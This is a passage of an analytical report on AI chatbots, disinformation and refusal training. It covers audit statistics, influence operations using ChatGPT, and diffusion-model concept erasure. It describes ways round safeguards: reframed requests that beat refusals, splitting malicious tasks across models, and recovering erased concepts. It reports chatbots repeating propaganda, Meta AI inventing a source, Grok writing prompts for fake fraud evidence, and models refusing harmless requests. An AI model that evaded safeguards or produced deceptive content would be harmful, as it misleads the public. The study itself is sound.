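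NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Older chatbots often replied that an event was too recent or too sensitive. With search, they answered, sometimes relying on unreliable pages, including some that Russian influence operations had planted. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers in 2024 had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics. Many of the refusals that disappeared therefore reflected caution about a whole topic rather than doubt about a particular claim.

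The chatbots also corrected more falsehoods in 2025. NewsGuard sorts replies into repeats of the false claim, debunks and non-responses, so debunks must have risen from 51 to 65 per cent. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26 to 35 per cent, much less than double. Whether the chatbots became worse overall depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With a penalty of 1 point per error, they would have scored 33 points per 100 questions in 2024 and 30 in 2025. With a penalty of 3, their score would have fallen from −3 to −40.

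NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives the rate for January 2026 as just over 28 per cent, based on testing 11 chatbots on ten false claims. NewsGuard tested the same chatbots on ten claims in May, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

A test published in August 2026 looks much more encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, wrote two questions about each, and put them to six chatbots with web access. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots left the narrative unchallenged in 12 of 180 responses, or 7 per cent. With ordinary search engines, every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood in 18 of 120 cases.

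NPR counted those 12 responses as complete failures because they never questioned the narrative, assessed it accurately or reached the right conclusion. The resulting 7 per cent excludes muddled responses, so it does not show that the failure rate fell from 35 per cent in a year. The chatbots clearly debunked the narratives only about three-quarters of the time, and the remaining responses were muddled. When asked about a claim that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. If muddled responses count as failures, the rate is about 25 per cent, close to NewsGuard's figure for January.

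The questions differ too. NPR asked neutral questions, such as whether an event had happened, and leading ones, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard's monitor also uses malicious prompts, written to get round the chatbot's safeguards. Its overall rate therefore includes both mistakes and falsehoods that the user requested.

NewsGuard's samples are also small. It tests each chatbot on ten claims with three prompts for each, which makes 30 answers, so the rise from 7 to 17 per cent that Axios reports for Google's Gemini is a change from two bad answers to five. Rates also differ a lot between chatbots. In August 2025, the rate was 10 per cent for Claude, according to Euronews (2025), and 57 per cent for Inflection's chatbot, according to Axios.

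The choice of news matters even more. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found a failure rate of 24 per cent in May 2025, when chatbots were tested on claims from a Russian network called Pravda. The rate was 40 per cent in an audit the following month, during the war between Israel and Iran, with chatbots debunking the claims in 198 of some 330 responses. They most often repeated the claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. NewsGuard concluded that chatbots are especially vulnerable during fast-moving conflicts.

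Both of those rates count non-responses as failures. A chatbot that admitted it couldn't verify the cargo plane story would score no better than one that repeated it. Kalai and colleagues criticise this kind of scoring. Training a model to do well on such an audit would teach it to guess.

### When the facts are missing

A data void is a topic on which little credible information is readily available. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's Bing and the researcher danah boyd developed the idea after 2016, when they noticed people taking over the results for search terms that hardly anyone else used (Data & Society, *Making Sense of Data Voids*, 2024). Someone who publishes enough pages about an obscure phrase can supply most of the search results for it.

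Lawfare describes false stories that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, used stolen aid to buy a casino hotel in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht. Honest news outlets had little reason to mention him alongside any of them before the rumours began. When NewsGuard tested ten leading models on these stories, several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

Penalising errors can at best teach a model to say that it has found no reliable evidence, since a penalty can't supply the facts the model lacks. Even this response is hard to train because the judge may have no evidence either. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects in encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that checkers could confirm fell from 94 to 56 per cent. The share they could show to be false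 stayed below 2 per cent, and they could not settle the rest.

*LLMPEDIA* takes this as a sign that the model does not state more falsehoods about obscure subjects. That conclusion is too generous, because a claim nobody can check may still be false, and Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that errors should be most common among rarely recorded facts. A judge that penalised only proven falsehoods would miss errors that can't be checked. Penalising every claim the judge couldn't confirm would catch them but also suppress a lot of true detail.

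Publishing the missing facts seems to help more. For *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight state-backed influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81 per cent of 2,268 responses, repeated it in 3 per cent, and left its truth unclear in the other 16 per cent. They rejected 93 per cent of fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, but only 76 per cent of the others.

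Those averages imply that fact checkers had covered only about three in ten of the fabrications. The 17-point gap may also overstate the effect of fact checks, because fact checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which other journalists are likely to have covered too. But an exploratory analysis found that models echoed the wording of corrections published in time for their training, which suggests that the corrections themselves made some difference.

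In a test by Full Fact, chatbots corrected some of their errors after it published articles on the claims. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question just before publishing each article, and asked again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in the first five months. ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model said a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window was real, and all three corrected themselves after the article was published. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and said the current Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims.

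Models did not reliably correct their answers even when the facts were available. After Full Fact debunked an AI-made image of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II Moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model used the article to correct their answers, but two other Gemini models still identified the picture as real.

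## Requests for false text: what a refusal can and cannot recognise

Training a model to say "I don't know" by scoring its answers doesn't help when a user asks for a false story, because the model doesn't lack facts and the user hasn't asked whether the story is true.

Between February and August 2026 the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, put false election claims to six chatbots. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed. A model that rejects a false claim may still write it up on request. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about 540 invented claims. GPT-5.5 accepted 2.6 per cent of them and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, accepted none,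 but neither model ever refused when told to argue for the claims in a post.

### One false story, four requests

Suppose four people each ask for a 300-word news report saying that the dam above a real town burst last night. It didn't.

Suppose a novelist asks a model for a news report of a disaster, for a chapter in which the hero reads the morning paper. The model can set the disaster in an invented town without hurting the novel, but anyone who wants to pass the report off as real news only has to change the town's name.

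Suppose a teacher asks a model for a fake news report so that pupils in a media-literacy class can look for signs of fakery. The model can add some signs, such as an unnamed expert, and list them in notes at the end. But the pupils' copy can't include the notes, so it contains only the fake report.

A researcher wants this false article and two thousand like it to train a classifier, a program that sorts real articles from fake ones. This is the hardest honest request to tell from a dishonest one, because a propagandist would also want many realistic articles with no signs that they are false. The researcher can't have such signs in the articles because the classifier would learn to rely on them.

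The operator of a news site might want a language model to write a false story about a dam. The request is easy to refuse if the operator admits that the story is false, but a request for 300 words about a dam, with no explanation, doesn't reveal that.

A judge that scored only content would have to give all four reports the same score, since they could be identical word for word. To score by intention, the judge needs evidence about the user, but in training it usually has only the request. It can rely on the purpose the user states, or estimate what most people who send such requests do with the reply. The harm also depends on what happens to the text afterwards. The novelist's page could circulate without the rest of the novel, and the operator's article might go unread.

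The argument that refusal training can prevent disinformation assumes that the request reveals its purpose, that the model can recognise the harmful piece of work, and that no other model will supply it.

### Does the request reveal its purpose?

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests for the dam report, 980 come from honest users and 20 from propagandists. Of the honest users, 900 mention their novel or their class and 80 give no reason. Of the propagandists, 16 give no reason and 4 pretend to be novelists. A model that refuses everyone who doesn't state a harmless purpose stops 16 of the 20 propagandists but also turns away 80 honest users. Once the propagandists learn the rule, all 20 say they are novelists, and the model stops none of them while still turning away the 80 honest users.

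In 2025, Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney found that a commercial language model refused a direct request for disinformation about Australian political parties but accepted the same request when they framed it differently. Several popular models behaved the same way. Tian and Rizoiu don't name the models or give success rates, so their tests show that reframing can work but not how often. They attribute this to safety training that mainly affects the first few words of a reply. Training that affects more of the reply would help, but it probably wouldn't fully solve the problem, because some honest users have good reasons to frame a request that way.

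Defenders of refusals can reply that many propagandists are lazy and that some requests reveal their purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. ChatGPT wrote the comments, and the users posted them on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. The instruction is weaker evidence of propaganda than it seems in hindsight, because a Russian job applicant who wants a cover letter to sound native asks for much the same help.

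A model can also fit its reply to the stated purpose. For example, it can set the novelist's report in an invented town. Someone who only claimed to be a novelist would then have to change the town to a real one, though in a text this short that takes a few seconds.

### How often models refuse

Yu and colleagues counted refusals by current models as part of a study that simulated a social network of six AI agents. One agent, the fabricator, had instructions to maintain that a false claim was true and to persuade the others. It read a simulated web, sent messages, and wrote posts of 200 to 300 words for the other agents to find. The claims were about things that don't exist, such as a Xiaomi wristband called the Rowan and a seventh member of the pop group IVE.

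Claude Sonnet 5 refused to write the fabricator's first post for 13 of the 540 claims (2.4 per cent). Claude Opus 5 refused for 3 (0.6 per cent). The other eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never refused.

Several features of the setting probably kept these numbers down. The instructions told the model to play a participant in an online discussion who sincerely believes the claim, so it was playing someone mistaken rather than someone lying. Most of the invented things, such as a wristband, look harmless, unlike a false evacuation order. The model also had to reply in a fixed data format with only a title and a body. Refusals usually depend on a stock opening, so a format that rules out that opening may suppress some of them.

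The prompts never mention research, but their numbered rounds and participant labels make them look like an exercise, and a model may more readily write falsehoods that seem unlikely to reach the public. All the prompts were in English, and refusal rates can vary with language.

Also, only explicit refusals are counted as refusals, so a half-hearted post counts as compliance. In one trial, GPT-5.5 wrote an article promoting the Rowan wristband but conceded partway through that Xiaomi's other wristbands are no evidence of the Rowan's launch.

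For these reasons, 2.4 per cent is a poor estimate of how often Sonnet 5 would refuse a real propagandist. It is also not obvious that the models should have refused more often, since an invented gadget is ordinary material for fiction or an advertising course. But Yu and colleagues also cite a 2026 investigation in which paid services published many promotional articles online for a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it. A model would have struggled to tell from the text whether a post about an imaginary wristband was written for an experiment or to deceive shoppers.

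### Can the model recognise the harmful piece?

A user can split even an openly malicious project into a series of harmless requests. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with models that are now old. They gave the difficult, innocent part of a task to a strong model that refuses malicious requests, and the easy, malicious part to a weak model that doesn't.

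The main experiment tested whether models could be used to produce working software with a deliberate security flaw. It used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus refused to write flawed code and scored zero. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model, was willing but succeeded only 2 to 3 per cent of the time. When Claude wrote only sound code and Llama then added the flaw, the success rate was 43 per cent. GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but a few marking errors could not explain a jump from 3 to 43 per cent.

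The gain varied a good deal with the weak model. Mistral 7B succeeded 24 per cent of the time alone and 50 per cent with Claude's help, while Llama 2 13B reached only 4 per cent with help. Jones and colleagues also got manipulative tweets more often from combinations of models than from any one of them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) later found that splitting tasks gave attackers a modest advantage on cybersecurity questions and a larger one on biology.

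The later study assumes that the attacker doesn't know the answer and needs the strong model to find it. A propagandist has an easier task because they have already chosen the lie. They can ask one model for an accurate account of how dams fail and another for a local newspaper's house style, then add the town and the date by hand. The weakest models failed at the malicious step in the software experiment, but in a news report that step may be a single sentence.

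Real influence operations use models for many tasks whose outputs no judge would penalise. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. They asked ChatGPT for social media posts, but also for code to automate logins, and had it extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and arrange data for spreadsheets.

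A developer can check the whole conversation instead of one message. A model that has just written the account of dam failures is then more likely to recognise the problem when the user asks it to change "could burst" to "burst last night". This works only if the user makes both requests in the same conversation. If the user splits them between two companies, neither company sees both requests. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to misuse without ever writing anything malicious. They also cite an earlier theoretical argument by Glukhov and colleagues that no refusal mechanism can guarantee safety, because a single censored model can solve all the harmless parts of some malicious tasks.

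### Will another model supply it?

A refusal prevents an article only if the requester can't get it somewhere else. Eight of the ten models in the study by Yu and colleagues never refused, and six of those eight are open-weight models that a propagandist can run privately. One company's tool can also undo another's safeguard. Ahmed describes asking Runway, an image generator, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots. Runway replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, but Google's Gemini put the ballots back when asked.

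A deceptive campaign can get some of its text without using a language model. The accounts that hid their Russian origins promoted a supposed research body called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, sometimes under the wrong author's name.

The best reply is that substitute models may be less persuasive. In one version of their experiment, Yu and colleagues always used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, as the fabricator, and ran the five agents it tried to persuade on a different model. It convinced 94 per cent of the Qwen3-32B agents, about as many as when Qwen3-32B was the fabricator. Stronger models were harder for it to fool. It convinced 10 per cent of Opus 5 agents, compared with 47 per cent when Opus 5 was the fabricator, and 31 per cent of GPT-5.5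 agents, compared with 52 per cent when GPT-5.5 was the fabricator.

This comparison is rough, because the version with the small fabricator used a sample of 100 claims instead of all 540. It still suggests that a propagandist whose requests the strongest models refuse could lose some persuasive power, at least with discerning readers. All the readers were AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether people read more like Opus 5 or like Qwen3-32B. A propagandist also wouldn't have to use Qwen3-8B, because Qwen3-235B, a far larger model from the same family, never refused.

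Refusals can slow the production of disinformation or lower its quality, but they don't make it unavailable. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much they hinder users who aren't trying to produce it.

### False refusals

A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) measured how the wording of training examples affects the number of false refusals. They fine-tuned four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, without previous instruction training, each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 replies to harmful requests. Such replies typically start with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" and then give a reason. They compared training on these replies with training on the reason alone, and with training on reasons that name the act in question, such as counterfeiting.

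They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon. Partial refusals and very cautious answers to the harmless requests did not count as answers. The ranges below cover two tests for each kind of request.

| Replies used in training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless answered | Mistral-7B: harmful answered | Mistral-7B: harmless answered |
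|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and reason | 2% | 39–41% | 0–1% | 49–55% |
| Reason only | 2–6% | 60–71% | 4–6% | 75–77% |
| Reason naming the act | 4–5% | 72–80% | 6–8% | 83–85% |

Trained with the usual stock phrase, Llama failed to answer about 60 per cent of the harmless requests. Kim and Kim argue that the phrase trains a model to react to alarming words instead of what the user wants. Removing the phrase and naming the act reduced Llama's failures to about 25 per cent, while the share of harmful requests it answered rose by two or three percentage points.

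Small differences in strictness can matter a lot when nearly everyone asking is honest. If the results for the 1,000 imaginary dam requests matched these tests, the stock phrase would leave 588 honest users without a proper answer. The more specific reasons would leave 245 without one, but would let through roughly one more harmful answer for every 2,000 requests.

The test questions are deliberately tricky, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. Current commercial models also have far more training than these small ones.

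But the dam requests would probably not behave like these tests, even with better training, because the novelist and the propagandist ask for the same act. A model that understands the sentence can tell blowing up a balloon from blowing up a house, but even a model with perfect comprehension would have to choose between refusing some novelists and helping some propagandists. A stricter penalty only changes how many novelists it refuses and how many propagandists it helps.

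### What account investigations caught

A company that runs a chatbot can also look at what an account does over weeks or months. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, whose accounts the company had banned.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Iranian operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little attention. Polishing articles and pitching them to editors is ordinary work for freelance writers. The byline was false, but a model can't tell from a draft whether its author exists.

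The Russian operators asked ChatGPT for fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread far enough to draw fact checks and official denials. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors.

In one of those reports, the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. At least one school held such an event. A Polish news report about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The event was real and the deception was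 about who had arranged it, so a penalty on false articles would not have applied.

A model has little reason to refuse a request to tidy up a progress report, but the report may show an investigator the whole operation. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians' use of AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught". The operators also sometimes took credit for events they had not caused, so OpenAI had to check their claims.

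The bans came late. The articles that OpenAI traced to the invented journalists date from July 2025 to October 2026. Both groups had already used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. Neither Antoniuk nor NPR mentions any refusals, so we can't tell from these two cases how much, if at all, refusals reduced the operators' output.

Investigations can find material that no refusal could have stopped. OpenAI found the International Burke Institute's website, which hosted copied articles, by following the AI-written posts that promoted it. If ChatGPT had refused to write those posts, the operators could have used an open-weight model on their own computers, leaving OpenAI with no account to investigate.

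## Deepfakes: what can be trained into a chatbot and what into an image generator

Companies have more chances to stop a fake picture than a fake article, because a picture usually passes through several programs before the user sees it. Yet in 2026, chatbots that rejected false election claims in conversation made convincing pictures illustrating them on request. Most checks on a picture don't involve training. The training given to image generators mostly targets names and objects, and a false scene may not contain any that a developer would forbid.

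Suppose the user who wanted a false report of a burst dam now also wants a photograph of the town's mayor in front of the broken dam.

### Where the picture can be stopped

In products like ChatGPT, the chat model reads the request first. OpenAI's 2025 system card for its 4o image generator calls the chat model a primary line of defence because its safety training lets it refuse to start the image tool. The chat model can also rewrite the request, for example by leaving out the mayor or turning the photograph into a cartoon. Developers train this behaviour with the same penalties they use for text.

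Long before that, the developer chose which pictures the generator would learn from. Google's technical report on Imagen 3 (2024) describes filtering out unsafe, violent, low-quality and AI-made pictures. Filtering shapes the model's weights without scoring its outputs or penalizing bad ones. It works better against gore than against deepfakes, because a generator that has learned harmless subjects such as dams, mayors and broken walls can combine them into a deepfake.

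The developer can also retrain a finished generator so that it no longer depicts a chosen person or thing. Researchers call this concept erasure.

OpenAI's 4o system also uses filters. Classifiers check the request after the chat model has passed it on, and a separate model, trained to reason about OpenAI's rules, checks the finished picture. OpenAI has to train these filters too, but that training doesn't change the generator.

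A consent check is a rule about whose face may appear. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video generator in September 2025, people could record their own faces and decide who could use them, and the system was meant to block other real people. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) contrasts this with Google's Nano Banana Pro, which had no stated rule against depicting public figures and depicted them in all nine test prompts that involved them.

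| Where | Does it change the generator's weights? | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model declines or rewrites the request | No, but it is training of the chat model | An innocent-sounding request, or direct access to the generator |
| Developer leaves pictures out of the training data | Yes, without a penalty | An uploaded photograph, or further training |
| Developer erases a concept | Yes | An uploaded photograph, or further training |
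| Filter checks the request or the picture | No | Running the generator without the filter |
| System checks consent | No | A face the system doesn't recognise, or an invented person |

Companies can also change what they allow. Midjourney, an image generator, blocked all requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2024 election. OpenAI loosened its rules in March 2025, letting its 4o image generator depict adult public figures unless they opted out. A rise in deepfakes of politicians after such a decision would not show whether training works.

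### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns from pictures that developers have deliberately spoiled. For each training picture, they compute

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

where a is close to 1 for a nearly clean picture and close to 0 for almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and a caption, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between that prediction and the noise the developers added. After enough examples, it can take a half-spoiled picture captioned "a dam" and estimate quite well which part of it is noise.

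The software makes a new picture in a few dozen steps, removing some of the predicted noise at each one. The early steps mostly determine the layout, and the later ones fill in detail.

A caption on its own has a rather weak effect, so the software usually makes two predictions at each step, one with the caption and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = without caption + w × (with caption − without caption)

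The value of w is typically about 7. The difference in brackets is what the caption contributes. When the caption names the mayor, that difference includes whatever the model has learned about her face.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues turned this difference round in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). Their method, ESD, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes a second copy. When the second copy receives the mayor's name, its prediction should match

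target = without name − η × (with name − without name)

where both predictions on the right come from the frozen copy and η sets how hard the training pushes away from her.

For example, one of the many numbers in the frozen copy's prediction might be 0.30 without the name and 0.50 with it. With η = 1, the target is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. When somebody later asks for the mayor with w = 7, the original model's guided prediction would be 0.30 + 7 × 0.20 = 1.70. The retrained model's is 0.30 + 7 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −1.10, provided its prediction without a caption hasn't changed. Guidance now pushes every step away from the mayor's features, so the picture usually shows somebody else.

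This is a training penalty because fine-tuning gives the model a higher loss for predicting the mayor than for predicting something unlike her. No judge has to look at pictures, and the developers don't need a photograph of her because the frozen copy already contains what they want to remove.

ESD erases something tied to a name by changing only the cross-attention layers, through which the caption's words influence the picture. It changes the other layers to erase something that can appear without being named, such as nudity. A developer who erases the mayor through cross-attention therefore weakens the link between her name and her face, but may leave most of what the model can do with faces unchanged.

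The formula applies only to models that predict noise. Some generators, such as OpenAI's 4o generator, produce pictures as tokens instead. Their developers can still penalise unwanted pictures, but they need a judge to score the pictures or a different training target.

### How well erasure holds

Erasing many people from an image generator at once used to be slow, and each round of fine-tuning disturbed the results of the last. In *SPEED* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues calculated the new weights directly instead of fine-tuning. They allowed only changes that left the model's response to a list of other concepts nearly the same. The method erased 100 concepts in about five seconds.

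So computing time is no longer much of an obstacle, but somebody still has to list the names to erase. All 435 seats in the US House of Representatives were up for election in November 2026, so there would be some 870 candidates if both main parties contested every seat. That is more than eight times as many names as SPEED erased in that test, for one chamber in one country, and the list changes at every election. Erasing a name can also affect other people who share it. If the mayor has the same name as a dead painter, erasing it may spoil the image when someone makes a harmless request for the painter's portrait.

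Amara, Humayun and colleagues tested leading erasure methods on more than 100 concepts in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025). They found that erasing one concept often also spoiled pictures of others that looked similar or were close in meaning. This is the image generator's version of a false refusal, except that the user gets a bad picture instead of an apology and may never learn why.

Erased concepts can also often be recovered. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues examined seven erasure methods and recovered erased concepts from all of them by changing only the input. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues distinguish two things erasure might do. It might stop the caption from steering the model towards the concept, or it might make the model unlikely to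 produce the picture however it is steered. Only the second would count as forgetting, and a test that enters the erased name and finds the face missing doesn't show which one happened.

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) reported that fine-tuning an altered model on seemingly unrelated pictures can restore what developers had removed. A user who downloads the model and adapts it to draw furniture might accidentally restore its ability to depict the mayor.

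### What a list of names misses

Even perfectly erasing the mayor's name would do little once the user uploads a photograph of her, because the generator can copy her face from the photograph into a new scene without having to recall it. People use the same ability to restore family portraits and try on glasses. A developer could train the generator to copy faces badly, which would ruin those uses, or it could use a filter to recognise the mayor. When Sora 2 launched, OpenAI restricted uploads of pictures showing realistic people. That protected people whose names no developer would think to erase, but it was a product rule rather than something the generator had learned.

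Checking the request for names also fails when the generator supplies the name. Chomnalez and Rubinson asked Nano Banana Pro for a picture of an MSNBC broadcast about a false assassination threat, without naming a presenter, and the picture showed a real presenter, Nicolle Wallace. For a false story about the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, the generator invented a social media post with the real chief executive's name on it. Only a check on the finished picture could have caught those names. In three of 30 cases, the generator added credible details that nobody had requested.

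Many deceptive pictures show no real person, including those of the woman who complained about church bells and the mushroom cloud that people passed off as Ukrainian. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tested image generators before that year's US election and found that all of them were vulnerable to prompts about false voting scenes, but only some to prompts about candidates. Midjourney did worst, failing in 65 per cent of test runs. Developers can easily block candidates' names, but blocking words like "voter", "ballot" and "drop box" would also block pictures for honest leaflets about how to vote.

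A photograph of a dam that leaves out the mayor could also be used in a disaster film or an engineering lecture, and a forger can add a real town's name later in a post's caption.

### The same claim in words and in pictures

The Brennan Center's 2026 study tested the same kinds of election falsehood in conversation and in pictures. For the conversations, the researchers used the profiles and posts of real election deniers and posed as people who sympathised with them. All six chatbots rejected the false claims, but the details in their responses were less reliable. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix's (2026) interview with Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, reports that half of the responses had an inaccuracy or a bad citation and one in three had a factual error. Ahmed describes how Claude correctly explained why bribing a single election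 worker couldn't rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

Norden points out that election conspiracy theories hardly change from one election to the next. That probably helped the chatbots, because they had plenty of rebuttals to learn from.

For the pictures, the researchers first asked the chatbots how to word requests to get the most convincing results, and all of them helped. They then asked for 100 prompts that would produce fake evidence of election fraud. Most of the chatbots refused, writing that this would spread disinformation. Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, provided the prompts. It wrote that some of them could lead to civil unrest, but also that election disinformation wasn't on its list of disallowed activities. In a later run, it still wrote all 100 prompts but didn't mention the list.

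With those prompts, every tool the researchers tried produced deceptive material. The results included a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, an invented raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

The refusals came when users openly described a campaign of deception. A single prompt for an image of a person at a drop box gives no sign of one. When a user asks whether voting machines are rigged, the chat model can compare the claim with what it has learned, but a description of a scene can't be true or false until somebody says where and when it happened. Training a model to better reject false claims therefore helps little with such prompts.

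Some refusals were also only partial. One version of ChatGPT declined to make a Homeland Security memo but offered one from a "Department of Hypothetical Security", marked as fictional. A faster version of ChatGPT then changed the name and removed the mark. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots were no better at catching fakes afterwards.

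Norden says that each tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. By that account, none of them was safe, but the phrase doesn't give a rate. It could describe a tool that complied with a fifth of the prompts or one that complied with all of them.

The researchers ran the image prompts again in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that, of the six generators, only OpenAI's had really improved. ChatGPT now consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, whereas in the spring it had occasionally made realistic fakes. Meta AI had become more permissive and produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused in April, though it garbled some of the text. Google's Gemini made more realistic pictures than before and no longer put a visible watermark on them, according to EconoTimes'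 *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The pictures still had an invisible watermark. The other tools had changed little.

OpenAI's cartoons show that a company can fix this kind of failure within months if it wants to, though the fix may not have come from training, since a new line in the chat model's standing instructions could have had the same effect.

### Candidates and front pages

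NewsGuard got very different results for ChatGPT in the same month. Its *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates 80 per cent of the time. The generator may have changed between the two tests. Another possibility is that OpenAI's safeguard covered scenes of election fraud but not embarrassing pictures of candidates. If so, the pattern of 2024 had reversed, at least for ChatGPT, and it was now easier to make fake pictures of named politicians than of ballots.

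On 4 December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) followed with a test of whether ChatGPT would forge newspaper front pages about European leaders. Wannenmacher (2026) describes the test in *Klingbeil und Epstein*, a fact check for the Austrian organisation Mimikama. NewsGuard took 18 debunked claims, entered each in two languages, and asked for a realistic newspaper page. ChatGPT Images 2.6 complied with 33 of the 36 requests. NewsGuard hadn't named any newspaper, so ChatGPT chose which ones to imitate. For one false story about a German politician, it used the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in one picture and *The Wall Street Journal* in another.

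ChatGPT warned the user not to share the page as a real report in the text below the forged *Journal*. Anyone who received only the picture would not see that warning. A judge that scored the text of the reply might have rated it highly for honesty.

NewsGuard has run similar tests since 2024. In an early test, it gave three image generators 20 prompts based on false stories, and OpenAI's DALL-E made only two of the pictures. In 2025 it tested Sora on 20 claims and Nano Banana Pro on 30. The 30 claims were divided equally among health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, brands and Russian influence operations. The right-hand column below gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each result (a 95 per cent interval) if every prompt were an independent random draw.

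| Generator | Year | Made the fake | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 2024 | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |
| Midjourney | 2024 | 9 of 20 | 26–66% |
| Grok | 2024 | 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| Sora 2 | 2025 | 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2025 | 30 of 30 | 89–100% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.6 | 2026 | 33 of 36 | 78–97% |

Even with samples this small, the results show that all the generators from 2025 and 2026 complied more often than not. The ranges for Sora and ChatGPT Images overlap too much to rank one against the other. The gap between DALL-E and ChatGPT Images is far too wide to be chance, but it combines the effects of different prompts and OpenAI's decision to allow public figures.

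The true uncertainty is larger than the table suggests. NewsGuard doesn't choose its prompts at random. For Nano Banana Pro, it picked recent false claims that a picture could plausibly support. The front-page test used every claim twice, so the 36 requests are closer to 18 separate trials. The tests also contain only false claims, so they can't show how often a model refuses harmless requests, such as one for a mock front page for a retiring editor.

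NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells services to AI companies, including the database of false claims from which it takes its prompts, so a generator that fails 30 times out of 30 is good advertising for it. That is a reason to read its headlines with some care, but not to dismiss the counts, because anyone can look at an image and see that it is a forged front page, and organisations that don't sell such services have found much the same.

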